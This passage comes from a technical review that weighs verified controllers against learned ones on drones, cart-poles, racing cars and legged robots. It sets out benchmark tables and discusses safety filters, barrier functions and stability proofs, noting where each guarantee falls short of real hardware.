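The statistical check also passed networks that failed outside the training simulator. Curcio and colleagues tested networks from the first round of the loop, which had already passed on the starting ellipsoid. On the real cart, the version trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole. Neither version finished the drone course in the manufacturer's simulator, and the one trained with noise crashed. Networks from the final round succeeded on both machines. The size of the verified region may therefore predict whether a policy will work on hardware, as Curcio and colleagues suggest, although the later networks had also trained for longer.

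### Very small networks

Tools that prove properties of neural networks struggle with large ones, so verification would be easier if small networks performed as well. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using the same cart and drone and the same training loop. Each network had two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units, and the controllers ran at 50 or 100 steps a second. A drone network with twelve inputs and four outputs has between 44 and about 1,600 parameters.

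On the cart, networks of all five sizes passed the 1% check at both speeds, with similar worst-case scores. On the drone, the two smallest sizes failed at 50 steps a second, and only the smallest failed at 100. Among the sizes that passed, larger networks tended to have smaller verified regions. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the evolution strategy, which estimates its search direction less accurately when there are more parameters to adjust. Reinforcement learning with an adaptive penalty produced one passing network in ten attempts on the cart and none on the drone.

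Networks with as few as about 8 units per layer, or roughly 210 parameters for the drone, performed as well as the larger ones tested. That is close to the size of the 177-parameter controllers that tools have certified exactly. Network size is therefore no longer an obstacle to a real proof, but the drone's twelve state variables remain a serious one, and Cao and colleagues verified their networks only by sampling. They didn't test networks above 32 units per layer, so a much larger policy might still fly better.

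Simulation ranked two controller designs in the reverse of their order on a real drone. Cao and colleagues trained a second set of networks that add a correction to the linear controller. On the simulated drone, these did better on every measure, with all five sizes passing at both speeds and with higher worst-case scores and larger verified regions on average. On the real drone, the best of them crashed at both 50 and 100 steps a second, while the best network without the linear controller completed the course. Cao and colleagues again blame the linear controller's inaccurate model. A statistical certificate had approved both designs.

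### Separating the rule from the check

None of these trials measures how much the specification itself reduces performance. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci's benchmark of simulated walking figures gives a rough idea, because some of its tasks exist both with and without a speed limit. The basic rule is to avoid "unhealthy" states such as a fall. Each figure scores points mainly for moving forward fast, so the speed limit works directly against the score.

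Curcio, Mancini and Tronci report a verified minimum score for their own policies. With 99% confidence, the policy stays within the rules and reaches at least that score in 99% of runs. They compare this minimum with the average scores that other researchers reported for reinforcement-learning policies without a guarantee.

| Figure | Verified floor | Best unverified average | Verified floor, speed limit | Best unverified average, speed limit |
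|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 | 6,288 | 6,621 |
| Ant (four legs) | 6,505 | 10,133 | 3,016 | 3,297 |
| Walker (two legs) | 6,482 | 7,397 | 3,099 | 3,210 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,763 | 4,104 | 1,574 | 1,716 |

The speed limit cut the verified scores by 49 to 58%. Under the same limit, the verified lower bound was only 3 to 9% below the best average score among eight algorithms that treat the limit as a soft constraint, and most of those policies exceeded the limit at times. In these figures, the speed limit reduced performance many times more than verification did.

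Without the speed limit, the gap was larger for the ant, at 36%. The gap doesn't reflect the guarantee alone, because a guaranteed minimum is normally below the same policy's average and because Curcio, Mancini and Tronci also used a different training algorithm from their competitors. Their algorithm took 16.6 hours for the humanoid on up to 1,000 cores, while the others took between 5 and 20 hours on one graphics processor.

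They also repeated the training with 1% random error in the sensors and motors. Without the speed limit, the verified floor fell by 10 to 13% for three of the figures and by 27% for the walker. With the speed limit, it changed by less than 5% for all four. A speed-limited figure seems to have room to absorb errors, like the stopping robot whose sensors reach far enough ahead. Part of the drop comes from the noise itself, which would hurt any controller.

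Unverified policies often fail even the basic rule of staying out of unhealthy states. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci ran the same check for this rule alone on 25 ready-made policies that a public library provides for these figures. Six passed, four of them for the hopper.

### Safety filters on small machines

A safety filter allows a more direct comparison, because the same learning algorithm can train with and without it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts filters by how they handle unsafe actions. Suppose again that the cart's policy outputs 8 newtons and anything above 3 is unsafe. Action replacement substitutes a safe push chosen at random or by a backup controller. Action projection substitutes the nearest safe push, 3 newtons. Action masking restricts the policy's choices to safe pushes.

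The survey's benchmark covered a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. Every filter prevented all violations, while the unfiltered policies kept breaking limits even after training converged. On the quadrotor, averaged over the algorithms, replacement scored higher than projection or masking and intervened least. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward each time the filter intervened raised the score above the unfiltered average and reduced interventions further.

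*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) reports scores with and without a filter for three tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a planar quadrotor, and running a building's battery and heat pump. PPO and SAC are standard algorithms that learn from sampled runs, and SHAC also uses the simulator's derivatives. The "nearest" filter is action projection. The "shrinking" filter pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set, even those already safe. Scores closer to zero are better.

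| Task | Algorithm | No filter | Nearest | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Building | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
| | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |

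The choice of algorithm matters more here than the filter. PPO gained a lot from filters on both balancing tasks, probably because they kept its exploration near the balanced position. SAC's performance collapsed on the pendulum with a filter because its updates rely on the probability of the action it chose, while the machine carried out a different one. The filter did not lower the best score on the pendulum, but it lowered the best score on the quadrotor from −157 to −251 and raised it in the building from −2,739 to −1,843. Walter and colleagues tuned the algorithms without filters and kept those settings, which puts the filtered runs at a disadvantage. They also left out training runs that never converged.

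Changing the filters to give the algorithm a better learning signal then closed the quadrotor's performance gap. The gap had therefore arisen because training failed to find good policies that existed under the filter. One remaining drawback was computing time, which rose at least fourfold on the pendulum.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why the learning signal disappears. If the filter reduces both 8 newtons and 5 newtons to 3, the cart moves the same way and the reward is the same, so the algorithm cannot learn that 5 was closer to acceptable. They call this action aliasing. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

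On a planar quadrotor, with the TD3 learning algorithm, the filter intervened about 194 times per run, probably at almost every step. The penalty reduced this to 46 and improved the score from −49 to −43, although scores varied widely between runs. On the pendulum, the policy almost never triggered the filter even without a penalty, and adding the same penalty worsened the score from −12 to −45. The best pendulum score, −7, came from a policy that triggered the filter about 17 times per run. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of lost performance.

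In these balancing tasks, the safe states surround the target, so the specification rarely forbids the best action. Markgraf and colleagues also tested a navigation task in which at least one obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal. In that task, the best action is usually unsafe, and the best safe action lies at the edge of what the filter allows. The correction penalty, which had helped on the quadrotor, slightly worsened results for A2C, their second learning algorithm, because it pushed the robot away from the edge where it needed to drive.

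## Agile flight: model-based against learned controllers

Guarantees are most likely to reduce performance in tasks like drone racing, where the best action lies at the limit of what the drone can do. The fastest lap uses nearly all of the motors' thrust nearly all of the time, so a controller that holds some thrust in reserve for surprises has to fly more slowly. In the balancing tasks described above, the best action usually lies well inside the safe set.

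### Seven gates, three controllers

Much of the belief that learned policies outperform model-based controllers comes from one experiment. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with two kinds of model predictive control on a track of seven gates.

- Trajectory tracking starts with hours of computation to find the fastest possible trajectory, which fixes where the drone should be at every moment. MPC then keeps the drone as close to this schedule as it can.
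- Contouring control uses a path without a schedule. MPC pushes the drone along the path as fast as possible and penalises distance from it.
- The learned policy has no path at all. At each step of training, the reward is the distance gained towards the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast turning. A collision loses 10 points. The network has two layers of 256 units, which comes to about 76,000 parameters.

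All three controllers were designed using the same simple equations for a rigid drone. Song and colleagues tested them in a simulator that used those equations with random changes in thrust and drag, in a second simulator with a detailed model of the airflow around the propellers, and on a real racing drone. Each simulated test had 50 random starting positions. The table gives the average lap time and the share of runs that succeeded.

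| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no lap, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no lap, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned policy was the slowest of the three controllers in the simple simulator, but it kept working when the drone's behavior differed from the equations. The trajectory tracker's plan already used all the thrust the motors could produce, which left none for corrections, and on the real drone it crashed straight after launch.

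The dataset published with *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing* (2023) lists the 50 simulated trials for each method but no real flights from this comparison, so the 85% success rate is hard to interpret. If it came from 17 successes in 20 flights, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

Model-based control can fly this track reliably at lower speed. In earlier work, Foehn and colleagues planned a trajectory with less thrust than the drone could deliver. Every flight succeeded, and the lap time was 6.12 seconds, 14% slower than the learned policy. The time to fly a fixed path is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the available acceleration, so a 14% longer lap corresponds to giving up about a quarter of the acceleration. An expert who tuned contouring control at the track reduced the lap time to 5.8 seconds.

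Which controller is better depends on how much time a failure takes up. The learned policy is 0.77 seconds per lap faster than the cautious tracker, but at 85% success it fails about 0.18 times per completed lap. If recovering from a failure takes more than 4.4 seconds, as replacing a broken propeller does, the cautious tracker completes more laps in the long run.

None of the losing controllers was verified. MPC for a drone must solve a difficult optimisation problem about a hundred times a second, usually with a local search that may not converge, and Foehn and colleagues' thrust reserve was an engineering choice made without a proof. The 0.77 seconds therefore does not measure how much time a guarantee adds. A robust proof would also need a reserve, though, so 0.77 seconds may be a reasonable first guess at the uncertainty loss on this track.

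### Better optimiser or better objective

Song and colleagues then investigated whether the learned policy performed better because reinforcement learning is better at optimising or because it optimised a more useful objective.

To test whether reinforcement learning did better because it is the better optimiser, the researchers trained it on the trajectory tracker's objective, with the same weights. It followed the trajectory less accurately than MPC did, so it was, if anything, the worse optimiser. Both controllers completed the lap in the optimal 4.9 seconds in the simple simulator, and both failed in the realistic one.

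To test the second explanation, they trained two policies with the same algorithm and no domain randomisation. One followed the time-optimal trajectory and the other maximised progress through the gates. Both flew well in the simple simulator. In the realistic simulator, the trajectory-following policy failed while the gate-progress policy passed every gate with a fast lap, so the difference came from the objective.

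Following a schedule is a poor objective for a drone that has fallen behind. At 20 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second puts the drone two metres short of its reference point. The controller then commands more thrust than the motors can supply, or cuts a corner and hits a gate. A policy whose only objective is to reach the next gate doesn't have to catch up with a schedule.

The experiment omits one of the four combinations, MPC with the gate-progress objective. Song and colleagues argue that classical methods cannot optimise this objective because it is not convex. If they are right, the loss does come from the optimisation method, but indirectly, because the method limits which objectives can be used.

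This result matters for verified controllers because most stability proofs for drones concern convergence to a reference trajectory. A controller built around such a proof is therefore designed for trajectory tracking, the objective that performed worse. A safety proof doesn't need a reference trajectory, since a requirement like "do not touch the gate" can be written as a barrier function that doesn't specify where the drone should be at each moment. It may therefore be easier to combine top speed with a proof of safety than with a proof of accurate tracking.

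Model-based racing has also improved since 2023. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (Zhao, Schlüter and Brunke, 2025) used data from earlier laps to speed up later ones and cut lap times by up to 61%, although the largest gains probably came where the starting controller was badly tuned. *DQ-MPCC* (2026), a newer form of contouring control, lapped a real course 10.5% faster than its baseline without retuning after simulation. An MPC-based drone in *On Your Own* (2025) lapped slightly faster than a top human pilot on an instrumented track. Song and colleagues' policy was only 3% faster than contouring control on completed laps, so improvements of this size could have closed the gap in speed, though perhaps not in reliability. The tracks and drones differ too much between studies to tell.

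### Giving both sides the same advantages

Kunapuli and colleagues found in their review that comparisons often favoured the learned controller, and they also measured the effect of each advantage. They simulated a drone with a rigid arm whose tip had to follow smooth looping curves. An automatic search tuned the eight gains of their geometric controller on the same reward that trained the learned policy. They then removed the advantages one at a time. The table shows the average position error in metres over 1,000 trials.

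| Advantage removed | Geometric controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Automatic tuning (a person sets the gains) | 0.167 | not possible |
| Tuning or training on the tracking task (hovering instead) | 0.153 | 0.172 |
| Information about the path ahead | 0.318 | 0.406 |

Information about the path ahead matters far more than the other two. A researcher who gives it to the learned policy but not to the geometric controller would report errors of 0.117 metres for the policy and 0.318 metres for the controller, and could conclude that learning is nearly three times as accurate. With equal information, the learned policy's error is only 14% lower. On the armless quadrotor described earlier, it was about a quarter lower.

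In tests by Kunapuli and colleagues on a drone with an arm, the geometric controller scored 13.79 out of 15 and the learned policy 13.62. This is effectively a tie, because the difference is small compared with the variation between trials. On the plain quadrotor, the learned policy had a modest lead, at 14.20 against 13.45. The paper concludes that geometric control beats reinforcement learning on the reward itself, reversing the claims of earlier papers, but the quadrotor scores contradict this.

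The ball-catching test showed a larger difference. One learned policy observed the tip of the arm, and the other observed only the drone's centre of mass, as the geometric controller does.

| Time to reach the ball | Learned, sees the tip | Learned, sees the centre | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |

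The geometric controller catches up only when it has about two seconds. The policy with the restricted view also beat it at every shorter time, so the geometric controller's view of the drone can't be the main problem. The likely cause is its layered structure, as Kunapuli and colleagues suspect. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation, because the controllers in this test had been tuned or trained to recover quickly to a hover, which suits catching fairly well.

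The learned policy did much worse when its training simulator left out motor lag and saturation. When tested with these effects, a policy trained without them had an average error of 0.856 metres, and its reward fell to 2.9. A policy trained with them had an error of 0.164 metres. Kunapuli and colleagues think the first policy had learned to switch the motors abruptly between extremes, which works only if motors respond instantly. The geometric controller was much less sensitive, with errors of 0.234 metres when tuned without motor effects and 0.183 metres when tuned with them.

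A proof based on the same simple equations would not have caught this failure, because the policy really does fly well on them.

The geometric controller was less robust than the learned policy to uncertainty about the drone's mass, inertia and thrust. When each varied by up to 20%, the best geometric controller had an error of 0.161 metres and the best learned policy 0.113 metres. Tuning the geometric controller's eight gains on a wider range of drones made it worse, while training the learned policy on a wider range helped slightly. Kunapuli and colleagues tested the controllers only in simulation.

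### Direct motor control

If layers slow a controller down, a network that commands the motors directly should fly faster than one that passes its commands through an inner loop. Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2024) tested this at Delft University of Technology with two learned policies, in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*. The baseline network chooses a total thrust and three rates of rotation, and a conventional inner loop works out the motor speeds. This loop uses incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), which measures the drone's acceleration and adjusts the motors to correct any difference from the acceleration required. The other network sets the four motor speeds itself.

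The inner loop needs spare motor capacity to correct disturbances, so Ferede and colleagues capped the baseline's rotation rates at 3 radians per second and limited its thrust. They chose the limits that gave the fastest stable flight they could achieve. Each controller flew six laps round four gates, once in simulation and five times on a real Parrot Bebop, a small consumer drone with a flexible frame.

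| Controller | Simulation | Real flights, average | Real flights, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct motor commands | 15.75 s | 17.35 s | 17.09 s |
| With INDI inner loop | 17.14 s | 17.40 s | 17.26 s |

Direct control was 1.39 seconds faster in simulation, or about 8%. In real flight, the paper reports a lead of 0.17 seconds, but this compares only the fastest run of each controller. The average lead was 0.05 seconds, and flights by the same controller differed by 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, so five flights per controller are too few to show which is faster.

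The inner loop lost only 0.26 seconds between simulation and reality, whereas the direct network lost 1.6 seconds. This is encouraging for verification, because a conventional inner loop is a small, well-understood component that engineers could plausibly analyse. On this drone, the thrust margin reduced speed about as much as modelling errors did. A stiffer racing drone with an accurate model might keep more of the 8%.

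### Learning inside a guarantee

Some flight controllers are both learned and guaranteed. Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, add a neural network to a geometric controller in such a way that training cannot break the stability proof. The proof uses contraction, which came up earlier. If two copies of a contracting system start in different states x and y and receive the same inputs, then after t steps

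|xₜ − yₜ| ≤ β αᵗ |x₀ − y₀|

where β is a constant and α is less than 1. The argument has four steps:

1. The geometric controller on its own makes the drone contracting. Pries and Ryll assume this.
2. At every step, the controller predicts the drone's next state from a model and compares the prediction with the measured state. If the model is exact, any difference must come from an outside disturbance such as wind.
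3. The network receives this difference, together with the path ahead, and outputs an extra acceleration. It is a special recurrent network that is contracting whatever its weights are, so bounded inputs produce bounded outputs.
4. The disturbance does not depend on the drone's commands, so the network's output cannot feed back into its own input. The extra acceleration therefore acts on the drone like one more bounded gust, which the geometric controller can already handle. The tracking error stays bounded.

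Because the proof holds for all weights, training needs no constraints and no checking afterwards. The search loss and proof-class loss could also be small. For linear systems, engineers have known since the 1970s that this construction can produce every stabilising controller. That result does not extend to a nonlinear drone with a finite network, but the method excludes far fewer controllers than a quadratic Lyapunov function does.

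Pries and Ryll trained the network on 100,000 looping curves, using the same cost function as the competing MPC controller. They compared three controllers in simulation, on paths that the drone could follow and on faster versions that exceeded its motors' limits. The table shows the average position error in metres.

| Path | Geometric | MPC | Guaranteed learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal loop | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
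| Vertical loop | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Figure of eight | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Horizontal loop, beyond motor limits | 2.39 | 1.77 | 1.42 |
| Vertical loop, beyond motor limits | 5.47 | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Figure of eight, beyond motor limits | 2.04 | 0.84 | 1.13 |

On the three paths that exceeded the motors' limits, the learned controller's error was at least 40% lower than the geometric controller's. MPC had a lower error than the learned controller on two of them. The learned controller computed each command in about 0.6 milliseconds, compared with about 3 for MPC.

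The learned controller was clearly the best at resisting disturbances. Pries and Ryll pushed the simulated drone sideways with a force of 15 newtons, about twice its weight, on 30 different curves. The learned controller crashed once and had an average error of 0.34 metres. MPC crashed eight times and the geometric controller twice, and their errors on the remaining runs were 0.71 and 0.65 metres. On a real drone in a strong artificial wind, the learned controller again strayed least from its path.

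However, this comparison is also uneven, because the learned network trained with random forces of up to 20 newtons and receives a running estimate of the disturbance, while the version of MPC tested against it had neither. A version of MPC that estimated the wind would probably do better.

The guarantee is also narrower than the abstract's phrase "universal stability guarantees" suggests. The proof gives no figure for the largest possible tracking error, so a drone can satisfy it and still hit the ground, which may be what happened in the one crash. If the drone's mass or drag differs from the model, the prediction error depends on the commands and the fourth step fails. Pries and Ryll note that there must then be a limit on how strongly the network reacts, and refer to other work for the proof. The assumption in the first step is doubtful whenever the motors saturate, as they must on paths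 beyond their limits, so the controller's most impressive tests were outside the conditions that the proof covers.

Pries and Ryll's results show that a learned controller with a design-time proof can match good unverified model-based controllers. They don't measure the performance gap between learned controllers with and without a guarantee, because the tests included no learned policy without one. Pries and Ryll report only that such a policy failed to train reliably without a curriculum of gradually harder tasks.

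Simpler models allow a stronger kind of assurance. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables, alongside a second network that measures the distance between neighbouring motions. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and the controller has roughly 2,900 parameters. Their method proves contraction at every state in a region, which they say earlier sampling-based guarantees could not do at this size. The proof does not apply outside the region, and some trajectories left it, but the controller brought them back. Proving that the drone stays in the region would take a further step.

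*Neural Robust Control on Lie Groups Using Contraction Methods (Extended Version)* (2026) learns a controller and its certificate together in a similar way, and reports better resistance to disturbances than a geometric controller on a simulated quadrotor. The controller has not yet flown on hardware.

### Speed with a safety filter

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, switched a safety filter on and off for a learned policy that flies through obstacles using a depth camera. Their filter takes the vector r from the drone to the nearest visible obstacle point and defines the barrier function B = |r|² − R², where R is a safety radius. It then finds the acceleration closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

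B̈ + α₁Ḃ + α₀B ≥ 0

with α₁ and α₀ tuned by hand. The table covers 400 simulated runs at each target speed. A run succeeds if the drone reaches the goal without a collision.

| Target speed | Success, filter off | Success, filter on | Average speed, off | Average speed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.8% | 3.03 m/s | 3.00 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 94.0% | 100% | 4.99 m/s | 4.90 m/s |
| 7 m/s | 52.3% | 75.0% | 6.99 m/s | 6.79 m/s |
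| 9 m/s | 37.3% | 47.5% | 8.70 m/s | 9.00 m/s |

The filter raised the success rate at every target speed and reduced the average speed by at most 3%. It intervened in about 13% of control steps. On these figures, the filter seems worth using.

The filter did not guarantee safety in practice. Zhang and colleagues describe it as projecting commands onto a provably safe set, yet more than half of the runs at 9 m/s failed. The calculation doesn't limit acceleration, so the motors may be unable to produce the "safe" command. It also assumes that the drone reaches the commanded acceleration instantly, and it considers only obstacles that the camera can see. A filter that accounted for all of these limits would have to intervene earlier and would probably slow the drone more.

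Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2026), in *FastBridge*, work out how the assumption about acceleration breaks the proof. If e is the difference between the actual and the commanded acceleration, the barrier function really changes at the rate

ḣ(actual) = ḣ(predicted) + ∇ᵥh · e

where ∇ᵥh measures how h depends on velocity. When the last term is negative enough, the filter's condition holds on paper and fails in the air. In their simulations, e was small below 1 m/s and grew rapidly with speed. Their remedy is a filter that uses the drone's full equations of motion, including the limits of each rotor.

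They compared the new filter with an earlier one, SAFER-Splat, which uses a simpler model of the drone and slows it down according to its distance from obstacles. At the speeds where both reached the goal, up to 3.4 m/s, the new filter's paths were 15% longer and the drone arrived 10% later. But SAFER-Splat could not get the drone beyond about 3.5 m/s, while the new filter reached 4.5 m/s. The more accurate model thus reduced performance at low speeds but let the drone fly faster.

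Even with this filter, there may be no command that satisfies all the constraints. Tscholl and colleagues therefore built a second version that can fall back on braking the drone to a hover. At every step, the filter simulates this manoeuvre from the current state and checks that it ends safely. This is the stopping robot's rule applied in three dimensions, and it limits speed in the same way. A real drone avoided every obstacle in all four test flights, but it was outside its certified set at 2.8% of control steps, mainly because commands took about 80 milliseconds to take effect and the proof assumes no delay. The guarantee for the model therefore applied only approximately to the flights.

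Two experiments with racing cars suggest that the design of a filter matters more than whether there is one. In *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026), a barrier filter increased a learned controller's average lap time from 40.4 to 40.6 seconds and reduced its collisions from two to one, but over only five laps. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) reports far more data, with 1,000 simulated races between small-scale cars for each filter. With a filter that only avoids collisions, the car stayed safe in 98.2% of races and took 111.4 seconds to complete two laps. With a filter that also accounts for getting ahead and staying ahead, it stayed safe in 98.0% and took 97.4 seconds. The first filter left the car stuck behind slower opponents, while the second let it overtake almost ten times per race. Neither filter reached 100% because both rely on learned estimates of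 safety.

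## Walking and running robots

A walking robot's equations of motion change every time a foot lands or lifts off. Many of the proof methods that work for drones, whose equations stay the same throughout a flight, cannot handle these changes. Researchers have verified simplified walkers and have compared unverified controllers on realistic legged robots, but nobody seems to have published a comparison between a verified controller and a learned policy on the same legged robot. The performance gap for walking is therefore unknown, and the existing evidence is only indirect.

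### Why footsteps are hard to verify

Engineers model walking as a hybrid system, in which the state changes smoothly while one foot swings and then jumps when that foot hits the ground. At the jump, the joint speeds change almost instantly and the legs swap roles. A certificate has to hold during the smooth part and across the jump, and the timing of the jump depends on the state. Each foot of a four-legged robot can be in the air, gripping the ground or sliding, so a model of the robot has up to 81 sets of equations.

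The state is also large. A typical four-legged robot has three motors per leg. Its 36 state variables are the 12 joint angles, six numbers for the position and orientation of the body, and the rate of change of each. Splitting each axis into ten pieces would give 10³⁶ boxes, compared with a trillion for a quadrotor.

A fall can become unavoidable well before it happens. *Walking with Confidence* (Smit-Anseeuw, Remy and Vasudevan, 2019) describes a two-legged robot that walks too fast to place its next foot far enough ahead. Each step speeds it up further, and it may take another couple of strides even though no command can prevent the fall. The proof therefore has to find the states from which the robot can continue without ever falling, because a rule like "keep the hips above 50 centimetres" can still be satisfied when a fall is already unavoidable.

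Ground friction is also uncertain. On a level floor, a robot cannot brake harder than μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. From 2 m/s, it needs at least 0.25 metres to stop on dry concrete (μ = 0.8) and 2 metres on ice (μ = 0.1). A proof that covers both surfaces has to assume ice, so a robot that cannot measure friction must walk on concrete as if it were slippery.

### Proofs about simplified walkers

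In 2017 Posa, Koolen and Tedrake, in *Balancing and Step Recovery Capturability via Sums-of-Squares Optimization*, calculated which pushes a two-legged robot can survive. Their simplest model is a point mass that stays at a constant height above a foot:

ẍ = (g/z)(x + r·u)

Here x is the horizontal distance of the mass from the centre of the foot, z is its height (1 metre), r is the foot's radius (0.05 metres), and u, between −1 and 1, sets where under the foot the robot presses. The robot can come to rest without stepping only if x + ẋ√(z/g) is within r of zero. If the mass starts directly above the centre of the foot, the robot can recover from a push that sets the mass moving at up to 0.16 m/s. One step of up to 0.7 metres, taken after 0.3 seconds, raises this limit to about 1.0 m/s.

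The exact answer for this model was already known, which makes it a good test. Posa and colleagues used the sum-of-squares search described earlier to compute an inner region from which their controller provably recovers and an outer region beyond which no controller can recover. The two regions nearly coincided, so the proof method excluded almost no recoverable states.

The gap between the regions puts an upper limit on the proof-class and search losses without needing a rival controller, because even a learned policy cannot recover from beyond the outer region. The gap widened when Posa and colleagues let the height vary and added a rotating body, which brought the state to six variables. The calculations took minutes to hours. In the larger models, their controller may still be close to the best possible, but the gap is too wide to show it.

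Sum-of-squares searches become impractical above about six variables, so later work first reduces the number of variables. Smit-Anseeuw and colleagues did this for a model of Rabbit, a research biped that moves only in a vertical plane and has ten state variables. Their controller makes the four motorised joints follow fixed functions of the standing leg's angle, which leaves only that angle and its rate free. An adjustable body lean adds two more variables. The search then finds a region of this four-variable space in which the robot can keep walking on flat ground within its motor limits.

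The region serves as a safety filter. A user commands the robot's lean, and the filter takes over near the region's edge. In simulations of the full model, the unfiltered robot fell backwards when commanded to lean back, and sped up until it fell when commanded to lean forward. The filtered robot departed from the commanded lean and kept walking. One weakness of the proof is that Smit-Anseeuw and colleagues replaced the true equations with polynomials and checked the error only on a grid of 810,000 states and at random points. The proof also excludes every gait in which the joints don't follow the fixed functions, which may be a large proof-class loss.

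Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging the Template and Anchor Framework for Safe, Online Robotic Gait Design*, described Rabbit with 14 variables, because they included the hip's position and speed. They proved safety through a simpler model, a point mass on two weightless legs:

1. Before the robot walks, a program computes how fast the simple model's leg could be rotating at the middle of each of the next three steps.
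2. It widens this range by a bound on how far Rabbit can deviate from the simple model.
3. While the robot walks, MPC chooses a speed and step length for which no value in the widened range leads to a fall.

In 300 simulated trials with random target speeds, this controller never fell. A version without the safety conditions fell in 2% of trials. Planning with Rabbit's full model also prevented every fall, but took 93 seconds, compared with 0.11 for this controller. Liu and colleagues built the bound in the second step from simulations, so the guarantee depends on those samples. The planner may also sometimes find no safe plan. They give no overall figure for how closely the robot followed its target speed, so it is unknown how much the safety conditions affect speed tracking.

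Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*, made such proofs much faster to compute. They enclose the state of a simple walker in an ellipsoid and follow the ellipsoid through one step, including the impact. If the ellipsoid at the end of the step fits inside the original, the walker never leaves the tube the ellipsoid sweeps out. The calculation takes about 20 seconds. For another walker with the same number of variables, a sum-of-squares method took 18 minutes and a more accurate method 36 hours. Because their calculation is fast, they could repeat it while adjusting the controller, which made the tube 4.25 times larger. They proved only that the walker stays in the tube, not that it returns to its normal gait after a disturbance.

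| Study | State variables in the model | Variables in the search | Motion covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posa and colleagues | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | Standing, and one recovery step |
| Smit-Anseeuw and colleagues | 10 | 4 | Walking on flat ground with a varying lean, speed not stated |
| Liu and colleagues | 14 | 1, plus speed and step length | Walking at 0.25 to 2 m/s |
| Madabushi and colleagues | 4 | 4 | One repeating gait |

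All four studies use planar models in simulation. The guarantees are looser on real robots. In *Multi-Layered Safety for Legged Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2020), Grandia, Taylor and colleagues had the four-legged robot ANYmal cross stepping stones. They put barrier functions for safe foot placement into both the MPC planner and the faster loop that carries out the plan.

Planners like this one use a simplified model of the robot, and a proof about that model doesn't automatically hold for the real robot. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) derives conditions under which it does, assuming that the difference between the robot's motion and the model's shrinks exponentially. A slipping foot can violate this assumption. *Optimal Reduced-order Modeling of Bipedal Locomotion* (2019) notes that neither its own simplified models nor the classical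 point-mass model guarantees that the full robot can carry out a planned motion.

### Model predictive control against reinforcement learning

Model-based control dominated legged robotics until about 2019, when Hwangbo and colleagues trained a policy in simulation that made ANYmal run faster than before and get up after falls (*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*). Miki and colleagues (2022) added sensing of the terrain ahead, and ANYmal finished an hour-long Alpine hike in about the time recommended for people (*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*). These results explain why the field moved to learning, but they don't show how a verified controller would have performed.

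Newer comparisons are less one-sided. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control* (Akki and Chen, 2025) compared MPC with a learned policy on a simulated Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, walking in a straight line at 0.5 m/s. The learned policy used less energy per metre than MPC. It also coped well with pushes, although MPC recovered better from the larger ones. The policy's performance dropped on slippery and uneven ground.

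One would expect this pattern if training tunes a policy closely to the conditions it has seen. But Akki and Chen tested only one version of each method, at a slow walk, and the drone comparisons above show how much tuning and training choices can change such results. A policy trained on slippery ground would probably have done better there.

On a small humanoid called BRUCE, model predictive control (MPC) has reached a higher top speed than a learned policy. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports a top speed of 0.18 m/s for the learned policy on the real robot, 28% below the 0.25 m/s that earlier work reported for MPC. The policy handled a broader range of surfaces and needed to compute commands only 50 times a second, compared with 500 for MPC. The speeds come from different studies, so the difference may partly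 reflect the floor or the state of the robot.

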